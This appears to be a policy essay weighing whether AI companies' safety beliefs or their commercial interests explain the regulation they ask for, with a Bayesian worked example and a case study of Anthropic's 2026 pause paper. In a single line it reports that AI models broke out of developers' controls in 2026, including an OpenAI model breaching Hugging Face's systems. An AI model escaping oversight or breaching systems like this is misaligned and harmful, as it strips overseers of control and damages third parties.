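# Do safety beliefs inside AI companies shape the policies those companies support?

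## AI companies' policy positions and two explanations of them

A few firms train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Five of these companies matter most to American policy: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each tells governments how it wants them to regulate AI, and each stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the rules they adopt. Several also employ, or answer to, people with a safety belief, meaning the view that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that developers or governments must act to prevent it.

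Observers explain the companies' policy requests in two ways. On the interest account, a company's positions follow from its expected profit, market share and legal exposure, and its talk of catastrophe is either for show or a sales tactic. On the belief account, safety beliefs inside a company lead it to take different positions from those that profit alone would have produced. A chief executive's sincere fear of AI is not enough to establish the belief account, because a cynic in the same job could want exactly the same law.

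### Who controls the companies, and how they take positions

The people whose beliefs could shape a company's policy positions depend on who controls it, and control varies a good deal among the five. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, although Sundar Pichai runs the business and Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, merged it into SpaceX in February 2026 and controls the combined firm.

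OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a less common type of for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI, where Sam Altman is chief executive. At Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has elected a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

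A company takes a policy position whenever it asks something of a government. Some of these requests are public. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, released in June, lists frontier model safety, security and accountability among its priorities, along with youth safety, workforce transition and energy infrastructure. Chief executives testify and write essays. Companies also spend on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Meta had set up its own political committee in 2025 to back state candidates friendly to the industry.

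Companies also make some policy requests privately. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill in Congress, which outsiders could read only because *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language and had been shared with a few congressional offices. He added that it left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and rejects it, arguing that everyone in Washington reads a circulated bill as a statement of what the sender is asking for, and that a weak opening text pulls later negotiations towards weaker terms. The draft is a poor guide to what Anthropic wants if Cimino is right,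 but a better guide than the essays if Mowshowitz is right, because Anthropic had to word it as law.

Conduct, meaning what a company does itself, is separate from what it asks of governments. In an example of conduct, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to gain time to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a policy position by publishing a call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

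Anthropic and OpenAI have both combined statements with action. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that carried Anthropic's news, has separate headings for proposed principles of legislation and the company's voluntary actions. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

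A company can have good reasons to act differently from the policy it supports. A unilateral commitment, a promise by one company to restrain itself whatever its rivals do, may lose that company customers without making the world safer. An industry-wide rule avoids this problem because it binds all competitors at once. A company that keeps racing while it asks for a law against racing may therefore be consistent, though it may also not expect the law to pass.

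### The White House accord, and where each company stands

All five companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general.) The accord followed a summer in which AI models had broken out of their developers' controls. In the most notorious case, an OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei and Brockman signed for the five companies, alongside Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

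*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the four practices the CEOs agreed to. Each company is to build internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team is to manage those controls, an outside auditor is to verify that they work, and an independent board committee is to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. Deutscher notes that several of the signatories were already following several of these practices.

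Nobody can enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. In early December the companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls; by 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first board review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

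The accord is nearly worthless as evidence about motives because everybody signed it. A company would sign it whether its leaders believed in AI safety and saw the accord as a first step or only wanted to prevent a real law. After the meeting, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg, whose company has generally resisted regulation, also told reporters "this is a start".

The companies' positions differ more clearly on the proposals before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that have appeared since early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases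 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the bills would preempt, or override, stronger state laws.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations had told Senate leaders the least they would accept: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter rules than Congress (ARI, 2026).

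**OpenAI**, whose requests have shifted more than once since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, now calls for shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Such limits could rise over time, and Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because the required demonstrations would restrain companies if someone other than the company judged them.

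**Anthropic** asks for the most in public. Amodei wants legislation to slow, or "pace", frontier development, but the leaked draft bill would do much less. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer. The bill would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, without giving Commerce the power to set safety standards in their place. The draft fails to meet the first and third demands in the advocacy groups' letter and meets the second only in form. Hashim says it does have good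 provisions on company security and containment failures. After the criticism, Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

**Google** signed the accord, and its March 2025 submission to the White House requested a single national framework in place of differing state rules on frontier models. **Meta** also signed but has been the most openly resistant of the five. **xAI/SpaceX** is harder to place because its position largely follows Musk's most recent statements. Musk supported SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and both Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

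All five companies faced the same choice in July 2025, when the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI could sign to show compliance with its AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI's partial acceptance and Meta's refusal fit their later behaviour in Washington fairly well. But these decisions predate the incidents of 2026, and signing added little burden for any company that had to obey the Act anyway.

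### The interest account

The usual starting point is Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders, and that one who spends the firm's money on a social cause beyond what law and ethical custom require is spending other people's money, in effect taxing them without a vote. This is an argument about what managers ought to do. It predicts what they will do only if investors sell their shares, boards dismiss managers and competitors undercut the firm when managers stray from pursuing profit.

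Friedman's objection does not apply to owners who give up profit for a cause, because they are spending their own money. Founders with voting control, such as Zuckerberg and Musk, come much closer to that case than an ordinary chief executive does, so they have more freedom to give up profit for a belief, if they have one. Friedman also remarked that much of what companies present as social responsibility is self-interest, and allowed that they may have good reason to present it that way.

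The essay takes the rules of the market as given, whereas AI companies are trying to write them, so the interest account also needs a theory of regulation. "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Firms want from the state what they cannot easily get in the market, above all barriers against new competitors. Each firm in a concentrated industry has enough at stake to organise with the others, while each member of the public has too little. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency or law that nominally restrains an industry comes to serve it.

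Capture alone does not explain why safety campaigners would help. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained this in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The two groups never needed to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had money to reward them.

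Yandle argued that regulation which lasts tends to have both kinds of supporter, and that the profit-seekers shape its details. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler had documented an example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmental groups (the Baptists) wanted cleaner air, and eastern coal producers (the bootleggers) wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. Both could support a rule that made new power stations install expensive scrubbers. The wording favoured the coal producers, because it required scrubbers even where burning cleaner western coal would have cut pollution for less.

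Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if licensing rules kept start-ups out. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he could also be suspected of self-interest, though that would not make his argument wrong.

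Karpf is similarly suspicious of Amodei's call for a slower pace, even granting for the sake of argument that the concern behind it is genuine. A limit on pace would favor whichever company was ahead when it took effect. When Amodei published the first pacing essay in September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

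The self-interest explanation also includes legal exposure. Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. For companies in that position, a federal law that replaces many state laws is financially valuable, whatever its effect on safety. Hashim interprets the leaked draft bill in roughly this way, as the work of a company protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it.

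The interest account can explain opposite positions. Anthropic might support a strict law to burden its rivals, or a lenient one to avoid the burden itself. Both explanations are plausible, but they cannot both count as successful predictions. Anyone who uses the account has to say beforehand which interest is at work, and accept that the prediction failed if the company does the opposite.

### The belief account

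The advocacy coalition framework explains the policies people support by their beliefs. Two American political scientists, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, developed it in the 1980s and set it out at book length in *Policy Change and Learning* (1993). They wanted to explain disputes over technical subjects such as air pollution and offshore drilling, in which the same people oppose each other for a decade or more. The framework calls everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject a policy subsystem, including officials, lobbyists, scientists and journalists. Within a subsystem, people who share important beliefs and coordinate their actions over time form an advocacy coalition. A coalition can include people from different organisations, such as a company researcher, a Senate aide and a campaigner.

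Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs into three layers by how hard they are to change.

- **Deep core beliefs** are a person's most general convictions, for instance about human nature, or about how to weigh liberty against security and present people against future ones. They apply to every subject, and changing them is akin to a religious conversion.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply those convictions to one subject: how serious the problem is, what causes it, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. They hold a coalition together, and they change rarely, usually after a shock from outside or a long build-up of evidence.
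- **Secondary beliefs** concern the means, such as which agency should act, where a threshold should lie or how well a particular test works. People revise these fairly readily, and they trade them away in order to protect the policy core.

A safety belief, as defined above, is part of the policy core. A preference for licensing over disclosure, or for perplexity over another measure, is secondary. With this distinction, the belief account implies that believers will be flexible about policy instruments but will hold firmly to their view of how serious the risk is.

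*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay (Amodei 2026), says that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs, measures that "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This fits the belief account, in which convictions stayed the same while requests followed political opportunity. An opponent would say that for years Anthropic asked for rules that burdened it little, and found a principled reason afterwards. The passage alone does not show which explanation is right. The turn to pacing in September, after the incidents had made stronger law thinkable, modestly supports Amodei's version, but the draft bill of the same autumn counts against it.

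The framework also includes a hypothesis about two kinds of organisation. Purposive groups, such as environmental or religious associations, attract members by a cause, while material groups, such as trade associations, attract them by material gain. (The terms come from Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson, who classified organisations by the incentives they offer.) Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair, who studied testimony at congressional hearings on offshore oil and gas, proposed that leaders of purposive groups have less freedom in what they say, because their members joined for the cause, will notice if a leader departs from it, and may leave. Leaders of material groups can change arguments, or sides, as long as their members keep benefiting.

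A company seems to be a material group, meaning that its members join for money. According to the belief account, some AI companies are also partly purposive, meaning that members join for a cause, because founders started them and scientists joined them out of concern about the technology. If so, their leaders should feel a constraint that the leaders of an oil company do not. This is plausible for firms that depend on a few hundred researchers who could easily move to a competitor. It becomes less plausible as the firm grows and those researchers come to own very valuable shares, since a person can then be a member for both reasons and may not know which is stronger.

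Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed the framework to explain policy subsystems, so applying it to a single company requires caution. A large AI company may well contain members of opposing coalitions, with its safety researchers in one and its lobbyists in another. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also described a "devil shift", the tendency of people in a long dispute to think their opponents more malicious and more powerful than they are. This tendency can affect both critics who see only greed in a company's draft bill and executives who see only hostility in the critics.

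### What a company's allies need to know

A company's motive for supporting a bill matters to advocacy groups and legislators because it affects what could end that support. A vote won with the help of a bootlegger, a company acting out of self-interest, counts as much as any other. But if circumstances change, such a company may withdraw because the bill no longer benefits it, whereas a company that supports the bill out of belief may withdraw because it no longer thinks the bill is needed for safety.

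The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the December version leaves stronger state laws in place. A company that supported the July text to avoid state laws has lost its reason to support the bill, and its allies should expect it to go quiet or ask for amendments. The change gives no such reason to withdraw to a company that supported the bill because it feared catastrophe, though that company may have other reasons. It might decide that the bill does too little, or that the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect is too long. It might also come to think that strict rules at home would only give the lead to less careful developers abroad, an argument that a company acting out of self-interest would also be glad to use.

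A company can also stop acting on a belief without anyone changing their mind, if the people who held it resign or lose control of the board. Outsiders get more warning that an ally by interest may change position, because they can at least partly see its costs and market share. To work with an ally by interest, a legislator has to keep the company's benefit in the text and read its proposed wording closely, as the environmentalists in the scrubber case might have done. With an ally by belief, a legislator can bargain over agencies, thresholds and dates, but it helps to know which people in the company hold the belief and whether they could still overrule the sales department.

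## How to tell belief from interest

A reputation for safety is worth money to an AI company. Businesses prefer a supplier that seems unlikely to embarrass them, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* treats Anthropic's popularity with software developers and corporate customers as a sign that its caution has helped its business. The same reputation helps a company hire researchers who worry about AI and might otherwise refuse to build it. Safety rules can also burden smaller rivals, as Andreessen argued. A company could therefore endorse a safety bill out of either belief or self-interest.

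The motives can also mix inside one person. An executive who fears AI may conclude that the world will be safer if her own company wins, and then see every sale as a contribution to safety. Thompson (2026) argues similarly in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. If Thompson is right, nobody at Anthropic is lying, but the belief mostly supplies good reasons for what the company would have wanted anyway for business reasons. That would count against the belief account, which requires beliefs to change what a company asks for.

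### Four tests

Outsiders cannot directly observe what a chief executive believes, so they have to infer it from what people said and did, and when. Four tests help, though each has a serious weakness.

The **priority test** is whether the people in charge held the belief before they could profit from it. Someone who warned about AI while working in another field did not invent the warning to sell a product. But an early belief shows only that the person was sincere at the time, and years of running a company can change what people believe or how much they will give up for it. Also, people who expect AI to become enormously powerful have reason both to fear it and to invest in it, so those who expected this early were fairly likely to end up worried about AI and also rich from it.

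The **cost test** is whether a position loses the company money, customers or power. It comes from the economics of signalling, which Michael Spence founded with a 1973 article, "Job Market Signaling". Spence showed that employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees too hard or too expensive to get. Similarly, an act is a costly signal of a safety belief if the losses would probably deter a company without that belief. If a cynical company would accept the same losses, observers can't infer belief from the act, however large the losses are.

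But outsiders rarely know the net cost of an act. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks looked expensive. Yet the company's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Shares rise for many reasons, and Amodei could not have counted on this. Still, a cynical executive might have ordered the same delay, expecting investors to read it as prudence or as a hint of how powerful the next model would be.

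The **comparison test** is whether companies with similar interests but different leaders take different positions. If they do, the leaders' beliefs are a natural explanation. But there are only five companies to compare, and their interests are not very similar. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, for example, while Anthropic sells access to its models. Investors and boards also tend to choose leaders whose opinions suit the business, so a company's interest can explain both its leader's opinions and its policy position.

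The **persistence test** is whether a position survives a change in the company's interests. A company that wanted a rule only because it hurt rivals should drop the request once the rule starts to hurt the company itself. This is probably the most useful of the four tests, but interests may take years to change, and the change is seldom clear-cut. A cynical company may also keep an unprofitable position for a while because a public reversal would look bad. A sincere company may abandon a position because the evidence about the danger has changed, which an impatient critic will mistake for hypocrisy.

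### How much one act can show

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability that goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives a way to work out how far an act should move an observer from one explanation towards the other. In its odds form, the rule is:

*odds of belief after the act = odds of belief before the act × (probability of the act under belief ÷ probability of the act under interest)*

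Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be moved by belief or by interest, and the company then endorses a mild safety bill. A company moved by belief would probably endorse it (probability 0.8), but one moved by interest might well do so too, for the publicity (0.5). The odds in favor of belief become 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 to 1, so the endorsement raises the probability of belief only slightly, from 50% to about 62%.

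Now suppose the company instead gives up a large contract on safety grounds. Even a believer might keep the contract, perhaps because the money pays for safety research, so the probability that a believer gives it up is 0.5. A company that cared only about profit would almost never give it up (0.05). The ratio is 10, and the probability of belief rises to about 91%. Giving up the contract is the better evidence even though a believer is less likely to do it, because a company that cares only about profit is so much less likely to.

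| Act (all numbers invented) | Probability under belief | Probability under interest | Ratio | Belief, starting from even odds | Belief, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a mild bill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| Declines to endorse the mild bill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% | 9% |
| Gives up a large contract | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| Keeps the contract | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% | 12% |
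| Gives up the contract when doing so wins other customers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 67% | 33% |

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts out thinking interest is four times as likely as belief will still think interest more likely after the endorsement, but will think belief more likely after the lost contract.

The ratio depends even more on how likely a self-interested company would be to give up the contract. If doing so would also win it admirers, recruits and other customers, such a company might do it a quarter of the time, and the ratio drops from 10 to 2. Real disputes are often about this probability. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026, for instance, its admirers and critics agreed about what it had done but disagreed about how surprising the refusal would be from a company that cared only about its business.

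Inaction is also evidence. With these numbers, declining to endorse even the mild bill is stronger evidence against the belief account than keeping the contract, because endorsing the bill would have been easy for a company that held the safety beliefs.

Many acts that require little sacrifice also don't add up to strong evidence of belief. A company that endorsed one mild bill for the publicity would probably endorse the next four for the same reason, so the last four endorsements add very little. Multiplying together the ratios of 1.6 for all five endorsements would give about 10.5, slightly more than the ratio for the lost contract, but the multiplication is valid only if each endorsement is separate evidence.

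### Executives' and workers' beliefs in other industries

Existing research can help estimate the probabilities. Political scientists and management researchers have studied how far beliefs affect what business people want and do, using samples of hundreds or thousands of people, far more than the handful the AI industry offers.

The study closest to the AI companies is a survey of technology entrepreneurs. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, approached 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and analysed those from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public at the same time, in February 2017.

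Financial self-interest does not fully explain the entrepreneurs' views. Most were rich, but 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. For example, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed strict, taxi-style regulation of Uber.

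The interest account predicts that company founders will oppose regulation, so Broockman and colleagues looked for cases in which the founders had nothing to gain. They asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public sample thought the florists' practice was unfair. Software founders do not profit from higher flower prices, so their answers suggest a general belief in markets that they apply to their own industry too.

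The researchers also ran a version of the priority test by surveying Stanford undergraduates who had not yet made any money. Of the computer science students, 57% wanted government to tax the wealthy but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 60% of the entrepreneurs and 39% of biology students. But 74% of the entrepreneurs wanted labour unions to have less influence, while the computer science students viewed unions much as other Democrats did. Apparently the entrepreneurs believed in markets before they started companies and came to dislike unions afterwards, either from experience as employers or because of their interests as employers.

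Students may anticipate their future interests, and Broockman and colleagues do not claim to have proved what caused the opinions. They also leave to later research what business leaders do when their beliefs conflict with their industry's interests. In their survey, beliefs and interests mostly favored the same positions on regulation. The two may conflict for an AI executive with a safety belief, and we cannot tell from the survey which would have more influence on the executive's policy positions.

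*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) comes nearer to that question because it measured what companies did. The study used political donations from the ten years before 249 chief executives got the job to classify how liberal or conservative they were. It then tracked their firms' record on corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary work for the public good beyond what the business needs, such as environmental programmes. Firms with liberal chief executives made greater advances than firms with conservative ones, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power.

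The design includes the priority test, since the donations came before the appointment. It also includes something like a persistence test. Liberal chief executives kept up their firms' programmes when profits were poor, while conservative ones cut back. In a passage reproduced in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), Chin and colleagues call the conservatives "fair weather supporters". AI companies may also have fair-weather supporters of safety, and in good years nobody could tell them from committed supporters.

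The finding doesn't establish that a chief executive's beliefs change what the company does, because a board that already wanted a greener company could have picked a liberal to run it. Later studies have also disagreed. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), which covered 751 chief executives, again found that liberals did more, but the size of the effect varied with the president's party. Other researchers have found no link between a chief executive's ideology and the firm's record.

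Employees' beliefs seem to matter as well. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick used the political donations of employees at Fortune 500 companies to measure each firm's prevailing ideology, and found that this ideology predicted advances in social responsibility. The effect appeared stronger in firms that rely heavily on skilled staff. Few firms rely on skilled staff more than AI companies do, so if the result applies beyond the firms studied, it should apply to them.

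Research on political giving shows evidence of both belief and interest. *Avenues of influence* (Bonica, 2016) covers the campaign contributions of directors and executives at Fortune 500 firms. Nearly all of them gave, mainly to politicians who shared their ideology. Even those who seemed to be seeking access usually put party and ideology ahead of a politician's power over legislation. Corporate political action committees, through which companies support candidates, gave less ideologically than the companies' directors and executives did.

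*Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso, 2025) examined donations by 401,557 corporate leaders at 14,807 companies from 1999 to 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with issues relevant to a leader's company, donations from such leaders to that member rose by 11%. The member's ideology had presumably not changed at the same time, so the increase is good evidence that leaders were trying to buy influence, though it is fairly small. An earlier version of the paper, *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?* (Teso, 2022), estimated that influence-seeking explained only 13% of the gap between what leaders gave to politicians relevant to their business and what they gave to others.

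These results suggest that a founder's personal donations are better evidence of the founder's beliefs than the company's political spending is. They also suggest that applying research on donations directly to policy positions will tend to overstate the role of belief. An executive can afford to follow an ideology when donating a few thousand dollars, but a federal law on frontier AI could be worth billions.

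Turnover can also change a company's outlook. Steel (2025), in *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, studied 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies and found that their average politics shifted from modestly conservative to roughly centrist, largely because new people replaced old ones. So when applying the persistence test to an AI company that has dropped a position, an observer should first check who has left.

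How much pay people will give up for a belief is a more direct measure of how much they value it. *Political Affiliation and Pay Slice* (Borghesi and Chang, 2018) found that Democratic chief executives accept less pay than Republican ones, both in absolute terms and relative to their senior colleagues. But the study was not an experiment, and the explanation may instead be that companies that pay modestly attract Democrats.

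If AI researchers would also accept less pay for a mission, that would support both accounts. It would mean that they care about the mission, as the belief account supposes. It would also give a cynical company a reason to profess a mission, because it could then hire good people for less. But a researcher who would take a somewhat lower salary for a cause might still not turn down shares worth several million dollars.

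### The June 2026 pause paper

The tests are most useful when belief and interest could each plausibly explain a company's position. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Three days later it published a paper in favour of being able to slow AI down.

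Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without people. They wrote that this had not happened and might not, but that Anthropic's own data pointed towards it. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and a typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

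They concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". On Anthropic's behalf, they said only that it expected to slow down if other leading developers did so and systems existed to verify it. They thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would change who was in front without giving governments and the public a way to decide what to do next. The paper therefore favoured an industry-wide rule over a unilateral commitment. It made no detailed request of any government, but promised research and meetings on how a pause might work.

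#### The dispute over its timing

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake that week. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put its valuation at $965 billion, its annualized revenue at $47 billion, and the valuation of its chief rival, OpenAI, at $852 billion. On the day the paper appeared, Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training AI models takes enormous capital and that public markets are well suited to provide it, as Yang reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. At the same time, another co-founder was explaining why the world might need to stop building AI models.

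The fullest version of the critics' case is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It argues that safety distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors and supports part of its valuation, so the company had good reason to advertise it when it was about to sell shares. The figures on Claude's coding also showed investors how good the product was. Anthropic then released two powerful new models on 9 June, five days after its paper. The Fudan researchers add that Dario Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others called for a six-month pause. They suggest that his company came to support a pause when it had reached its highest valuation.

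Others doubted the paper without relying on the dates. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the paper was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Not all the critics think the danger is imaginary. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined a public statement that accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

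The best-known reply to the general charge is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published in October. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

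This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the companies made up the danger, but a weaker one to critics of the June paper, who can accept that the danger is real and still suspect that Anthropic chose timing and terms that suited it.

#### What the four tests give

The belief clearly came before the money. Alexander cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. The specific proposal is much more recent. According to Yang, Clark used a London speech in May to call for a coordinated global mechanism to slow AI, so the idea was public before the filing. But a listing of this size takes time to prepare, and Anthropic was surely planning one by then.

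Amodei's missing signature on the 2023 pause letter deserves more weight than the three days in June. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and had a higher valuation in 2026. A company that cared only about its position would reject a pause when behind and welcome one when ahead, which is roughly what happened. Amodei's defenders can answer that the 2023 letter had no means of verification and that the 2026 paper requires it. Signing was weak evidence of sincerity anyway, since Musk signed and launched a competing AI company a few months later.

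Judged by what Anthropic stood to lose, the paper is almost worthless as evidence of belief. Anthropic promised to slow down only under conditions that did not exist and that no one expected soon. A believer would gladly publish such a promise and a cynic would lose little by it, so both are about equally likely to publish it (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The timing also does little to distinguish belief from interest. Between May and November, Anthropic raised $65 billion, filed to go public, released several models and listed its shares. Almost anything it published in those months would have come out shortly before or after something important to investors. The timing slightly favours interest, because a company managing its image would have wanted such a paper at about that time, whereas a believer would have been alarmed by the coding data whatever the date.

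On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two new models, citing national security. Anthropic withdrew the models from every customer to comply, but disputed the government's reasons. Thompson asks why a company that calls its technology dangerous would fight a government that tries to restrain it. Anthropic could consistently oppose the order and support the restraint proposed in the June paper, because the order bound one company and the proposal would bind all of them. But a company protecting its market share would make the same distinction.

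OpenAI is the company most similar to Anthropic, with a similar business and its own plans to list. In the same week of June, it published a federal policy blueprint. According to Fudan University's summary, OpenAI accepted that recursive self-improvement would be hard to govern but found only early signs of it, and left the pace of AI development to elected governments. Two similar companies with different leaders had taken different positions, which favours the belief account. By September, however, their positions seemed to have reversed. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Altman called a stock market debut "ill-advised" while Anthropic pursued one at a valuation of $2 trillion. Altman's reluctance might show concern for safety. But Garfinkle had already mentioned reports that OpenAI's finances were weaker and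 its shares in less demand, so waiting may also have served the company's interests.

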